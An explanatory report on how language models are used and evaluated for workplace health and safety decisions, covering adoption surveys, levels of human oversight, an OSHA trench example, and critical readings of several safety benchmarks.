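# Human oversight of language models in workplace safety decisions: what evaluations can and cannot show about readiness for autonomous use

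## What is a language model asked to decide in workplace safety?

Health, safety and environment (HSE, usually called EHS in American sources) is the work an organisation does to prevent harm to people and their surroundings. It ranges from checking the label on a drum of solvent to deciding whether a crew may go back into a plant after a gas alarm. Much of this work relies on text such as regulations, procedures, permits, inspection notes and incident reports. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and increasingly images and produce text in reply, so safety departments had obvious uses for them.

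### How far AI has spread in safety work

The fullest recent figures on AI use in workplace safety come from *The Safety Shift* (2026), a survey of 1,053 American safety leaders by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council in February and March 2026. Of these leaders, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and 2% no use. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software under the name Enablon, so it has an interest in the result. The survey's definition of AI also includes tools such as equipment failure forecasting, so these figures don't show how widely language models are used.

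Other surveys give a more modest picture of AI adoption. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) surveyed nearly 1,000 people in July 2026, and 86% placed their organisation in an "exploratory" or a "transformative" phase, but the exploratory phase includes organisations that are only discovering or piloting AI, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026). Risk & Insurance's *Safety Leaders Build A.I. Programs Slowly as Ethics and Data Gaps Persist* attributes to ASSP the finding that 58% are still in discovery and 5% are fully integrated. Cority, another software vendor, surveyed 2,000 senior leaders worldwide for its *State of EHS+ Technology* (2026). Only 5% said that AI was part of all their workflows, though 95% said that their teams or frontline workers already used AI tools outside approved systems. In Britain,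 the training provider Astutis found that only about one in ten safety professionals actively used AI, as reported in FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*.

Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in who answered and what they were asked about. A senior leader answering for a whole company can count a single camera system as AI use, whereas Astutis asked individuals about themselves. Partial use appears to be the norm in the American figures, and much of it involves unapproved tools.

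### The HSE cycle

Safety work is a repeating cycle of steps, and a language model can be used at any of them. The surveys rarely report language model use for each step, so for several steps the best available evidence comes from vendors' products and practitioners' accounts.

The loop starts with hazard identification, which means listing what could cause harm in a situation, whether or not a rule mentions it. *The 3-Tier Integrated Technology Risk Model for Occupational Safety and Health* (Pesina and Madkaikar, 2026) describes a common tool, the job safety analysis, in which someone breaks a job into steps, names the hazards at each step and picks a measure against each hazard. Practitioners now ask chatbots to write these analyses. The trade magazine ISHN quotes one person's estimate that 50 to 60% of professionals use ChatGPT for procedures such as job safety analyses or confined-space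 entry protocols, though no survey supports the number. The leaders whom Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council questioned rated job safety and hazard analyses as the most effective way to prevent serious injuries and deaths.

Compliance assessment is a narrower task, in which the model judges whether a described or observed situation meets the safety rules that apply to it. Some systems use retrieval, which means they look up the relevant passages of a regulation and give them to the model with the question. ASSP's respondents reported automating compliance tasks but did not say how many used a language model to do so. Chaudhary and Uddin, in *Large Language Model Integration in Construction Safety*, reviewed 60 journal papers and assigned 19 (31.7%) to regulatory compliance and 7 (11.7%) to recognising hazards in images and video. Those shares measure research interest rather than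 use on building sites.

The next decision is which controls to use to remove or reduce a hazard. Safety professionals rank controls in a hierarchy: eliminate the hazard, substitute something less dangerous, add an engineering barrier, change how people work, and only then rely on protective equipment. *Safety Workers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that the software company VelocityEHS sells tools that flag hazards in a job description and suggest controls for them. The existence of these tools is not evidence that their suggestions rank high in the hierarchy, since a model can easily generate a low-ranked suggestion such as "wear gloves."

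Training and permits turn those choices into instructions. In a small 2026 survey of 135 leaders in North America and Europe, by the software vendor Evotix and the think tank What Works Institute, 70% reported chatbots or copilots for procedures or training, up from 44% a year earlier. Christina Brundage, one of two people who look after safety for 350 employees at a Cargill meat plant, says in *Making Safety Communication Understandable* that ChatGPT saves her time and helps her write so that workers understand. A permit to work, by contrast, authorises a particular dangerous job at a particular time. Only 30% of respondents to *The Safety Shift* had digitalised their permit systems, which limits how many could connect a model to one.

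There is little evidence on how language models are used in emergency response. ASSP's respondents mentioned monitoring with real-time alerts, and 42% of the leaders in *The Safety Shift* had digitalised emergency planning and drills, though that figure covers software in general. The report does not list emergency response among the strong applications for AI. A chatbot can draft an evacuation plan months ahead, but deciding whom to send where during a leak is a different task, and the surveys do not show how many organisations give it to a model.

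After an incident, companies report it, investigate it and take corrective action. ASSP's respondents use AI to develop reports, analyse incidents and spot patterns, and VelocityEHS sells separate tools for improving incident descriptions, proposing root causes and recommending fixes. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes how Saif Ahmad, a safety specialist at Kuwait Oil Company, built a model of his company's accident data without formal coding experience. Gemini wrote the first code, Claude refined it and ChatGPT summarised the results. The chatbots helped to build an analysis that people then discussed, whereas a product that names the root cause of a particular accident comes much closer to making the finding itself.

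If a hazard is missing from the job safety analysis, it will probably also be missing from the controls, training and permit that follow. An investigator may later take the same analysis as the record of what the organisation knew.

### Four levels of delegation

"We use AI for hazard identification" leaves open who decides. This reference distinguishes four levels:

1. Drafting: the model produces a text, and a person finishes it and makes every decision in it.
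2. Advice: the model recommends an answer, and nothing happens until a person decides.
3. Veto: the model decides, and the decision takes effect unless a person stops it in time.
4. Sole decision: the model decides and no person examines the case first.

In this report, human review means that a qualified person examines the model's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Autonomous use means that the output takes effect without a person examining that case first. A sole decision is always autonomous. A decision subject to veto becomes autonomous whenever the person who could have stopped it was busy, asleep or on another site, because it takes effect unless someone objects.

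The level depends on how people use an output, not on the product's label. If a supervisor signs a model's draft of a job safety analysis without reading it, the model has in effect made the decision alone, even if company policy describes its role as drafting. Drafting also involves choices that are hard to see. A reviewer can easily remove a wrong hazard from a list, but needs independent knowledge of the job to notice one that the model left out.

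Survey respondents mostly prefer AI to draft and advise. Only 15% of Cority's respondents would trust fully autonomous AI to make and act on decisions even in defined scenarios, and 85% wanted people to review, approve or decide. In *The Safety Shift*, the most common concern, at 51%, was overreliance on AI at the expense of human judgement. How organisations use AI in practice is harder to establish. In the Evotix survey, 59% of organisations use AI outputs for safety decisions, and 97% of that group report human review before anyone acts. Yet only 44% of the group, or roughly 35 of the 135 organisations surveyed, say that reviewers have explicit authority to disagree with the AI and document the disagreement. Reviewers in the other organisations may well overrule the AI anyway, but the survey gives little reason to assume that they do.

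### What the word "ready" has to name

More than 80% of the leaders surveyed in *The Safety Shift* said their organisations were mostly or fully ready to add AI tools, and 42% chose "fully". They were describing their organisation's culture, so their answers don't show whether a given model should judge scaffolding or whether someone needs to check its judgements.

A testable readiness claim has four parts: the system, the decision, the operating scope and the level of review. The system includes its version, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The operating scope is the set of sites, tasks, rules, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds. If any part is missing, the claim is too vague to test. For example, a model may be ready to draft toolbox talks in English for a warehouse but not to approve hot work in a refinery. Presumably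 no one has made such a claim for the unapproved tools that Cority's respondents described.

### A trench after a night of rain

Suppose a crew is laying pipe in a trench dug more than 5 feet deep in soil. It has rained all night, and at seven in the morning the foreman wants to know whether the crew can go back in.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the federal excavation standard, 29 CFR 1926.650 to 652. Section 652 requires the employer to protect everyone in the trench from a cave-in with a protective system. The crew can slope or bench the walls back, install shoring to hold them up, or work inside a shield (a trench box) that protects them if the walls fail. This trench does not qualify for either exemption from the requirement, which cover excavations made entirely in stable rock and those less than 5 feet deep where a competent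 person has examined the ground and found no indication of a potential cave-in.

Section 651 also requires a competent person to inspect the excavation, the adjacent ground and the protective system each day before work starts, as needed during the shift, and after every rainstorm, whenever the employer can reasonably expect workers to be exposed. If that person finds evidence of a possible cave-in, the workers must stay out until someone has taken the necessary precautions.

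Section 650 defines a "competent person" as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards in the surroundings and has "authorization to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them". The definition mentions no licence or examination, but it requires both knowledge and authority. Neither a labourer who reads soil expertly but cannot stop the job nor a project manager with that authority who cannot recognise a failing wall would qualify. A model that answered every soil question correctly would still have no authority to act. According to an article in the National Law Review, AI does not replace competent persons, and the employer keeps the legal duty.

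Some of what the foreman needs is in the rule text and its appendices. The rest is at the trench.

| Question this morning | What the text settles | What someone must find out on site |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trench need a protective system? | Yes, at 5 feet or deeper, unless it is entirely in stable rock | The actual depth, and whether the system is in place and undamaged |
| Does anyone have to inspect it? | Yes, a competent person, before work and after the rain | Whether that person has come, and what they found |
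| Are the sloped walls shallow enough? | Up to 45 degrees in Type B soil and about 34 in the weaker Type C, for simple slopes in trenches up to 20 feet deep | Which type the soil is now, from looking at it and testing it by hand |
| Does standing water matter? | Yes, no work in collected or rising water without adequate precautions | How much water there is, and whether it is still coming in |
| Is anything too close to the edge? | Excavated soil and equipment must stay 2 feet back, or behind a restraint that holds them | Where the soil pile and the excavator stand, and what traffic passes |
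| Is the ground moving? | Signs of a possible cave-in mean workers stay out | Cracks along the edge, bulging walls, shifted shoring |

A model can read the rule correctly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that yesterday a crew cut the trench walls back to 45 degrees in Type B soil, which the appendices allow. If water is freely seeping from the soil this morning, the appendices class it as Type C, and the same walls may be too steep. A model working from yesterday's record would approve them, but it might well reject them if told about the seepage. Someone at the trench has to observe that seepage, and high scores on questions about the rule text do not show that a model will have this information. Photographs help, since current models accept images, and one clear picture of a bulging wall is reason enough to keep a crew out. A picture in which nothing looks wrong is weaker evidence,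 because there may be a crack behind the photographer.

At the drafting level, the model writes this morning's inspection checklist, and the competent person walks the trench and fills it in. The main danger is that the checklist omits a check, such as one for cracks in the ground behind the edge. At the advice level, the foreman types in what he sees, and the model replies that the soil type may have changed and that the crew should wait for the inspection. The competent person still inspects the trench and makes the decision, but a reassuring reply could lead them to inspect it less carefully.

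Under a veto arrangement, site software could combine yesterday's record with the weather data and mark the trench open at seven unless the competent person blocks it. If she is stuck in traffic and can't block it in time, the crew goes in. If the software makes the decision alone, it releases the permit with no planned human check. In both cases, workers can enter without the inspection that section 651 requires after rain.

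The risk also depends on whether the system can only stop work or can also allow it. If a system can only close the trench, a false alarm (a report of a hazard that is not there) makes the crew lose a morning, but if it can also open the trench, a miss (a failure to report a real hazard) can leave someone buried. Simpler machines already take precautions on their own. The National Law Review article mentions a forklift that slows when a pedestrian comes around a blind corner, but it advises that people should make the final call on stopping or restarting work.

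A readiness claim for this site might therefore be that a named version of a model can advise the competent person on whether rain has changed the protective system a trench needs. The claim would cover trenches between 5 and 20 feet deep on one contractor's sites, under the federal standard, and only when the model receives inspection notes made that morning. The competent person would inspect every trench and make every decision. If the contractor lets the model open trenches subject to veto, or gives it the previous day's notes, that would be a new claim requiring its own evidence.

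## How well do models answer questions about safety rules?

Before letting a model advise its competent person, the contractor in the trench example would want evidence that the model knows the excavation standard and can apply it to a described situation. This is fairly easy to test, because someone can write a question, settle the right answer in advance and put the question to many models. Models have scored well on such tests since 2024, but how informative a score is depends on who wrote the questions and whether they were multiple choice.

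### Exams written for people

Early tests gave models exam questions written for safety professionals. In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, 385 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the test bank of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals, which certifies safety staff in the United States, and from an app that prepares candidates for its exams. GPT-4o averaged 84.6% and GPT-3.5 averaged 73.8%, against a pass mark of about 60%.

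Scores varied around these averages depending on how the researchers worded the prompt and laid out the answer. GPT-3.5 ranged from 64.2% to 77.6%, and GPT-4o from 81.0% to 88.8%. The combination that gave GPT-4o its second-best result gave GPT-3.5 its worst, so a contractor can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will work well on another.

Both models did worst in science and mathematics and in emergency response and fire prevention. Sammour and colleagues also classified the errors in 42 answers to the hardest questions. Missing knowledge accounted for 38%, and some of these answers cited OSHA standards that do not exist. Flawed reasoning accounted for 31%, losing track of earlier information for 24%, and arithmetic for 7%. One reasoning error concerned free fall distance, which is how far a worker drops before fall protection starts to stop them. The question placed the anchor above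 the point where the line attaches to the worker, but the model answered as though the two were at the same height, as they usually are.

The researchers chose question banks that are not public so that the questions would not be in the models' training data. However, the app adapts its questions from a published study guide, so the training data may well include the underlying material.

The pass mark is also a limited measure because it reflects what a certifying body expects of a person. Such exams can be hard for people. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) cites a construction-management exam that only 233 of 691 candidates (about 34%) passed in spring 2024. But much of the difficulty for people is remembering a large body of material, and this is where language models have the greatest advantage. Passing therefore does not show that a model has the practical judgement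 an employer might expect from a certified person.

### What HSE-Bench contains

Certification exams cover the whole profession, including budgeting and leadership. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based HSE Compliance Assessment*, built a test for compliance assessment alone. They released it in May 2025 under the name HSE-Bench, with 1,020 multiple-choice questions from four kinds of source:

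- 448 questions come from regulations in the United States, Canada, China and Australia.
- 152 come from court cases, mostly Australian.
- 320 come from safety exams, starting from 80 questions on a study website.
- 100 come from 25 video clips of construction and similar work on YouTube.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from passages in regulations, judgments and other sources. For each passage, the researchers asked it for a workplace scenario, questions about it, a correct answer and plausible wrong ones. They then had GPT-4o make the scenarios harder, with conflicting records or unclear responsibilities, without changing the correct answer. Two experts then checked each question. For the videos, GPT-4o turned still frames taken every five seconds into a written description, so models can answer the video questions from text alone.

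This method can produce a thousand questions quickly, but the answers depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the regulations. Wang and colleagues argue that the answers are correct because the questions come directly from authoritative sources. GPT-4o could still have misread those sources, so the final check by the two experts is important. The researchers do not report how often the experts disagreed with GPT-4o or with each other.

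The rewriting could also change what a question tests. In the researchers' demonstration, GPT-4o-mini answered a question correctly in its original form but incorrectly once it was rewritten. The correct answer concerned a named dispute resolution programme, and the rewrite replaced the name with "an internal mediation process". The rewritten question was harder at least partly because this removed a clue. The question was also about unfair labour practices, which have little to do with safety.

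The environmental part of HSE also gets little coverage. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test for environmental law enforcement, describes HSE-Bench as mainly about workplace behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment, with little on whether a measured discharge exceeds a legal limit. Wang and colleagues themselves call incident response underexplored.

### One accident in four steps

Each scenario in HSE-Bench comes with four questions, one for each step of the IRAC pattern of legal reasoning: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. The researchers illustrate this with an invented accident at BuildRight, a construction company in New South Wales. A foreman under deadline pressure tells Alex, an inexperienced worker, to operate a crane he isn't qualified to use. Alex falls from a stack of beams and is severely injured. Company records wrongly list him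 as qualified, and it is unclear who should have checked.

The model chooses among four legal issues: whether the company trained Alex adequately, whether he had used cranes before, whether the company ensured its workers' health and safety, and whether the beams were stacked correctly. The answers about training and about health and safety are both defensible, because a duty to ensure safety includes training.

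The rule question has four laws and codes as options. The correct answer is the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, because it had replaced the Occupational Health and Safety Act 2000, another option, before the 2022 accident. A model that could identify only the older law would get this question wrong.

The best fit is that BuildRight did not assess the risks for inexperienced workers. Nothing in the scenario supports the other options, which are that it regularly updated its procedures, that it supplied safety gear without checking its use, and that it did not know the regulations.

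The model can answer that the company broke safety regulations by not providing adequate training, that it put production ahead of safety, that it lacked proper documentation, or that it promoted a culture of safety. The first is the most natural legal conclusion, but the foreman's deadline supports the second and the false record gives some support to the third.

The four steps are a sensible way to find where an assessment goes wrong. A model that picks the wrong law has a different problem from one that picks the right law and misreads the facts, and a company might fix the first by supplying the text of the regulation. The example questions are less convincing. The rule question is worded as a request for the "primary legal issue", although its options are laws, and the scenario leaves out how operating a crane led to a fall from a stack of beams. If many of the 1,020 questions have similar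 flaws, some of the models' errors are probably reasonable answers that the key marks as wrong, and some of their correct answers come from eliminating weak options.

### Scores with and without answer options

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving any of them a search engine. When shown four possible answers, the models chose the right one about 90% of the time.

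The researchers then removed the four options and asked the models for a free answer. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model that converts text into numbers, to measure how similar each answer was to each of the removed options. From this they calculated a score called AUC-ROC, which here is the share of wrong options that were less similar to the answer than the right option was. For example, if the answer was closer to the right option than to two of the three wrong ones, the question scored two thirds. The models scored about 70% on this measure.

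| Step | Average AUC-ROC of all models, no options | Accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with options |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 70.17% | 91.30% |
| Rule | 60.75% | 90.58% |
| Application | 66.96% | 96.58% |
| Conclusion | 64.27% | 96.99% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance tends to decline in the later steps, but their figures fit the simpler reading that recalling the rule is the hardest step. The average score recovers after that step, and when given options, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the last two steps than on the first two. That would be fairly good news for a safety department, because retrieval can supply a rule the model fails to recall.

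The researchers did not give the test to safety professionals, so there is no human score to compare with the 90%. An expert might score 98% or, given how some of the questions are worded, 85%. No one appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. The results cover models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, and their developers have since replaced all of them.

### Do the models match wording or reason?

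Wang and colleagues infer from the drop from 90% to 70% that the models rely largely on "semantic matching", picking the option whose wording best fits the question rather than reasoning from the rules. If so, this would matter a good deal on a site, because a foreman's questions don't come with four answers to choose from.

The drop alone doesn't prove it, because the two scores use different measures. Random guessing would score 25% on accuracy but 50% on AUC-ROC. The researchers are right, though, that this difference doesn't explain the models' lower score. A question earns full marks on AUC-ROC only if the model ranks the right option first, so the models can have done that on at most about 70% of questions. If both tests used plain accuracy, the gap would be at least as large.

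The bigger problem is the use of BERT to judge answers by text similarity, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, since "the company is liable" and "the company is not liable" share nearly all their words. The options in HSE-Bench average about 10 words or fewer, while a free answer can discuss several laws and several parties. The researchers suggest that this difference may have hurt the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores fell more than those of the ordinary models when the options were removed (29.72% against 25.52%). One proposed explanation is that they covered several viewpoints, which a safety manager might prefer, and so strayed from the wording of the expected answer.

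One of the paper's own case studies, about a fatal accident at a drilling site in Queensland, also supports this. The company had not updated its safety plan after a similar incident elsewhere. Without multiple-choice options, DeepSeek-R1 answered that the company could be liable both for its driller's actions and for its own failure to update the plan. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of loose reasoning that leads to an inaccurate conclusion, but a human marker would probably have given it credit. One of the four options was that the company was liable because the driller acted within the scope of his job, and DeepSeek-R1's answer gave essentially that reason and added another.

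The researchers could have added a simple control by asking experts to write correct free answers and scoring those with BERT too. If the experts had scored 95%, the models' 70% would be a serious weakness, but if they had scored 75%, the models' result would mostly reflect the scoring method.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested models on 480 questions about the rules and guidance of 116 occupations, some of them from OSHA. The models answered each question once with six options and once with none, and three judges compared the free answers with the source text. Without the options, GPT-5.4's score fell from 60.3% to 54.2%, Claude Opus 4.6's from 62.4% to 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 58.7% to 50.6%.

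Losing lucky guesses would produce drops of about that size. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses evenly among six options on the rest, a score of 60.3% means that it knew about 52%. The same calculation gives about 55% for Opus and 50% for Sonnet. All three estimates are within about two points of the scores without options. This is only a rough check because real models don't guess evenly, but it gives little sign that the options helped in any way other than by allowing guesses.

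The scores are lower than on HSE-Bench partly because Krishnan and colleagues removed easy questions, and the remaining ones often depend on knowing an exact figure. One was about how much anaesthetic gas a vet can be exposed to while operating on a large animal. OSHA's guideline is no more than 2 parts per million over a period of up to an hour. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose a wrong limit because they failed to recall the number, which better reasoning would not have fixed.

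*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), however, reports that the best-performing of 60 models scored lower when researchers reworded the exam questions. Small changes in wording should not affect a model that fully understands the subject. The exams covered software testing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety rules. In the fall distance error that Sammour and colleagues found, which is more relevant to workplace safety, the question described an unusual arrangement and the model answered for the usual one.

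Models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, but HSE-Bench doesn't establish that this explains most of their success. The most useful test for a safety department would be to change one fact that should change the answer. In the trench example, the department could give the model the same inspection notes twice, once with dry walls and once with water freely seeping from them. A model that approves the 45-degree slope both times is matching a familiar pattern.

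### All four steps at once

An actual compliance decision requires all four steps to be right. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the steps of each scenario into one longer question with four options. The reasoning in one option was correct throughout, and the other three each had one or two errors in random places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.06%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.42%, and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 61.60%.

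Some decline is to be expected even if nothing else changes, because small error rates add up. If Claude's errors on the four steps were independent of one another, the chance of getting all four right would be the product of its step scores:

0.9130 × 0.9058 × 0.9658 × 0.9699 ≈ 0.7747, or about 77%.

That is already well below its scores of 91 to 97% on single steps. A buyer who sees only the step scores could easily overestimate how often the whole assessment is sound.

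The remaining nine points are harder to explain. Errors may not be independent, since a confusing scenario can cause several at once, but that would raise the expected score above 77%. The score would be lowest if no two errors fell on the same scenario. Claude's four error rates add up to about 25%, so even then it would get all four steps right about 75% of the time, provided that the step scores cover the same scenarios with equal weight. Its actual score was 68%, so accumulated errors alone can't explain the gap.

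The change of format probably explains the rest. The combined question requires the model to compare four long passages that may differ in only one detail, which is harder than choosing between four short phrases. But it is easier to guess, since a blind guess is right one time in four, compared with one time in 256 for guessing all four separate questions correctly. The model can also reject an option after finding one mistake, without knowing the right answer to every step. The 68% and the 77% are therefore not strictly comparable, and the gap between them doesn't measure a lack of legal reasoning.

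The combined test is still closer to a reviewer's work, since reviewers often receive a complete and fluent assessment with one error. On this evidence, the better models of early 2025 picked the fully correct version about two times in three.

### Asking for several experts

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the scores by changing the prompt. In their "Reasoning of Experts" method, the model takes on several expert roles suited to the case. For the drilling accident, DeepSeek-R1 chose a workplace safety lawyer, a safety management consultant and a specialist in employers' liability. The model works through the four IRAC steps in each role, gives an opinion, and then combines the opinions into one judgement.

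Compared with five commonly used prompts, the method raised average accuracy by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points on DeepSeek-V3 and by 3.4 to 5.2 points on DeepSeek-R1, bringing both models to about 93%. These averages are a better guide than the paper's best-case improvement of 25.01%.

It is not clear why the method works. The published prompt includes an instruction to reply with a single letter and no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it replies, so it can write out the experts' opinions in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 does not reason first, so if it followed the instruction, it never wrote those opinions, yet it still gained about three points. The "think step by step" prompts included the same instruction, which may be why they brought no improvement.

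One model generates all of these experts' answers, so they aren't independent. If the model lacks the information that a law has been replaced, every expert is likely to cite the old one. A company that uses such a prompt gets a more structured and perhaps slightly better answer, but not an independent second opinion.

### A vendor's own score

Companies that sell safety software have begun to publish their own benchmarks, which often cover newer models. SALUS Technologies sells Rosie, a construction safety assistant that retrieves text from a collection of safety documents. In *Rosie*, Jacobs and Ayvazov (2026) report a July 2026 test with 1,023 multiple-choice questions. One question is how often, and at what voltage, an employer in Michigan must test a fibreglass tool used on live power lines.

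| System | All questions | Exact specifications | Equipment manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie, with retrieval | 95.0% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.0% | 79.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.3% | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |

The comparison favours Rosie because a language model wrote the questions from SALUS's document collection, and Rosie could search for the answers while the other four models had to rely on memory. A general model is unlikely to have memorised a figure from one manufacturer's manual. The results are good evidence that looking things up helps with exact figures, but they don't show that Rosie would do better than GPT-5.6 Sol if both could search the same documents, because SALUS did not test that.

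The report lists Jacobs and Ayvazov as both authors and reviewers. They say experts validated the questions but do not say who the experts were or what they did. They have published the questions, answers and test software, and they warn that the multiple-choice format may overstate performance. The documents Rosie searches are not public, so outsiders can rerun the test on the general models but cannot repeat Rosie's search.

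Rosie's errors deserve more attention than its lead. It got about 51 questions wrong, which Jacobs and Ayvazov attribute mainly to ambiguous specifications and conflicting rules between jurisdictions. But in their own comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right answer to 37 of those 51 without any documents, while guessing would have produced about 13. Most of these questions evidently had an answer that another system could find, so a buyer should ask to see them and check whether Rosie's wrong answers indicated any uncertainty.

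## How well do models find hazards when no answers are offered?

A multiple-choice question about the trench would already mention the seepage or the crack behind the edge, so the model would only have to work out what that meant for the crew. The competent person's checklist starts blank, as do most hazard lists, process studies and site calculations. These tasks are harder to test than knowledge of the rules because someone has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains.

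### Hazards in 404 laboratory scenarios

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested models on both kinds of task for research laboratories. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with a picture, and 404 short written scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The researchers tested 19 models. Most were from 2024, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were from early 2025.

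GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answering 86.55% correctly. On the scenarios, where the models had to write their own lists of hazards, the best score was 67.85%. This score is the share of the points in a full answer that the model covered, so the two figures measure different things. Experts working with a language model wrote down the points for each full answer, and o3-mini then checked whether each point appeared in the model's answer. The researchers reviewed more than 200 of o3-mini's judgements and found no mistakes.

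In one scenario, a researcher tears a glove on a metal instrument while moving bacterial cultures onto growth plates in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Bins for contaminated waste are nearby and a supervisor is present. The models answered four questions about each scenario.

| What the model had to list | Part of the answer key for the torn glove | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Most common hazards | Infection from the bacteria; contamination carried to surfaces | 70.31% |
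| Harm to the laboratory environment | Contaminated work surfaces and instruments | 63.83% |
| Most likely incidents | Exposure through the torn glove; a poor response to it | 56.35% |
| Improper operation | Not replacing the glove at once; not reporting the tear; improper use of the biosafety cabinet | 52.91% |

The models did worst on improper operation, meaning mistakes people make while doing the work. The answer key probably explains part of that result. The researcher in the scenario has only torn a glove, so the key lists mistakes she might make next, and a model gets no credit for naming other plausible ones. The scenario doesn't mention a biosafety cabinet, so a model can earn the point for the cabinet only by knowing that such work often calls for one, although good inspectors also notice what is missing.

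GPT-4o failed more plainly on another question, in which students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. It had to list the common risks that remain even if everyone uses the equipment correctly. Its answer mentioned flammable vapours, the open containers and a faulty temperature control, but described only the danger of fire from each. The answer key had three points: ignition, burns from hot containers or spilled solvent, and the health effects of breathing the vapour. GPT-4o covered only ignition. A student reading its answer would see several sensible warnings and no sign that two kinds of injury were missing.

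The models did much better when someone had already named the dangerous action. In a second task, the researchers described an unsafe step and asked what would follow, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85%. Some of the steps were easy to judge, such as putting more sharp metal instruments near the work surface. The result still suggests that the models could often explain why something was dangerous but failed to mention it unprompted. A supervisor could learn more by asking such a model about particular steps of a job than by asking it to list everything that might go wrong.

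Most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower when Zhou and colleagues gave them reference passages with each question. The passages were the two most relevant results from a search system built over documents from OSHA, the World Health Organization and similar bodies. The researchers suspect that the passages distracted the models from details of the scenario. That is plausible, because a question about a voltage limit contains the words to search for, but a description of a room does not name a hazard nobody has noticed. The search system was also very basic, and a better one might have helped.

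Extra training did help, at least for a small model. After training on half of the scenarios, Llama-3-8B nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards in the other half. The test can't show how much of this gain came from recognising hazards more fully and how much from learning what these particular answer keys tend to contain.

### Longer lists score higher

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, had the best hazard score. Zhou and colleagues traced this odd result to the length of its answers. The score rises with each point in the answer key that a model covers and doesn't fall when the model adds something irrelevant, so a model that lists fifteen hazards has more chances to match the key than one that lists six.

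To check this, the researchers had the models list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards. GPT-4o and o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini at every length, and the differences among the commercial models became much smaller. Most models still scored higher with longer lists, but going from 3 hazards to 5 raised scores more than going from 5 to 10. The models seem to have put many of their most useful points first.

A fixed length makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how many of the listed hazards are real. A model that must name ten hazards for a job with four has to pad the list. The scoring also gives every point in the key the same weight, so missing a fire lowers the score no more than missing a minor burn. If a company chooses a model using a test that counts only how many points in the key are covered, the test will favour whichever model writes the most, and someone on site will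 then have to read it all.

### What the human score covers

The researchers also tested people, but only on multiple-choice questions. They wrote four questionnaires of 25 questions each, on biology, chemistry, physics and general laboratory safety. They received 50 valid responses, from 15 undergraduates, 33 graduate students and 2 postdoctoral researchers. The average score was 65.52%, and the highest was 83%, roughly level with GPT-4o.

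These results don't show that GPT-4o knows more about laboratory safety than people who work in laboratories. Most of the participants were students, and none could look anything up. Most questionnaires took between 5 and 15 minutes, or 12 to 36 seconds per question. Zhou and colleagues believe that experts with reference material could score almost perfectly, but they did not test this.

No people took the hazard-listing test, so the 67.85%, like the scores on HSE-Bench, can't be compared with a human score. It shows that the models' lists were incomplete when measured against the answer key, but not whether people would have written more complete ones.

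### Working through a process design

Chemical plants use a more systematic method than a free list. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a process design and asks, for each flow, pressure and temperature, what would happen if it deviated from what the designers intended. For the cooling water to a reactor, the team asks what could stop the flow, such as a closed valve or a failed pump, what would happen next, and which safeguards would prevent or limit the damage. The team records each chain of cause and consequence, called a scenario, in a worksheet.

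Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same piping diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, and compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on F1, which measured similarity to the expert worksheet by combining precision (how much of the model's output matches the expert worksheet) with recall (how much of the expert worksheet the model's output matches). But when the researchers checked whether the scenarios made sense, they found only 19 to 37% valid.

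As with the free answers in HSE-Bench, similar wording doesn't make an answer correct. A row that lists the wrong valve as the cause of high pressure looks much like one that lists the right valve. Here the researchers also checked validity, which shows how large the error is. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the range that Lee and colleagues report, about 7 to 13 of those were usable.

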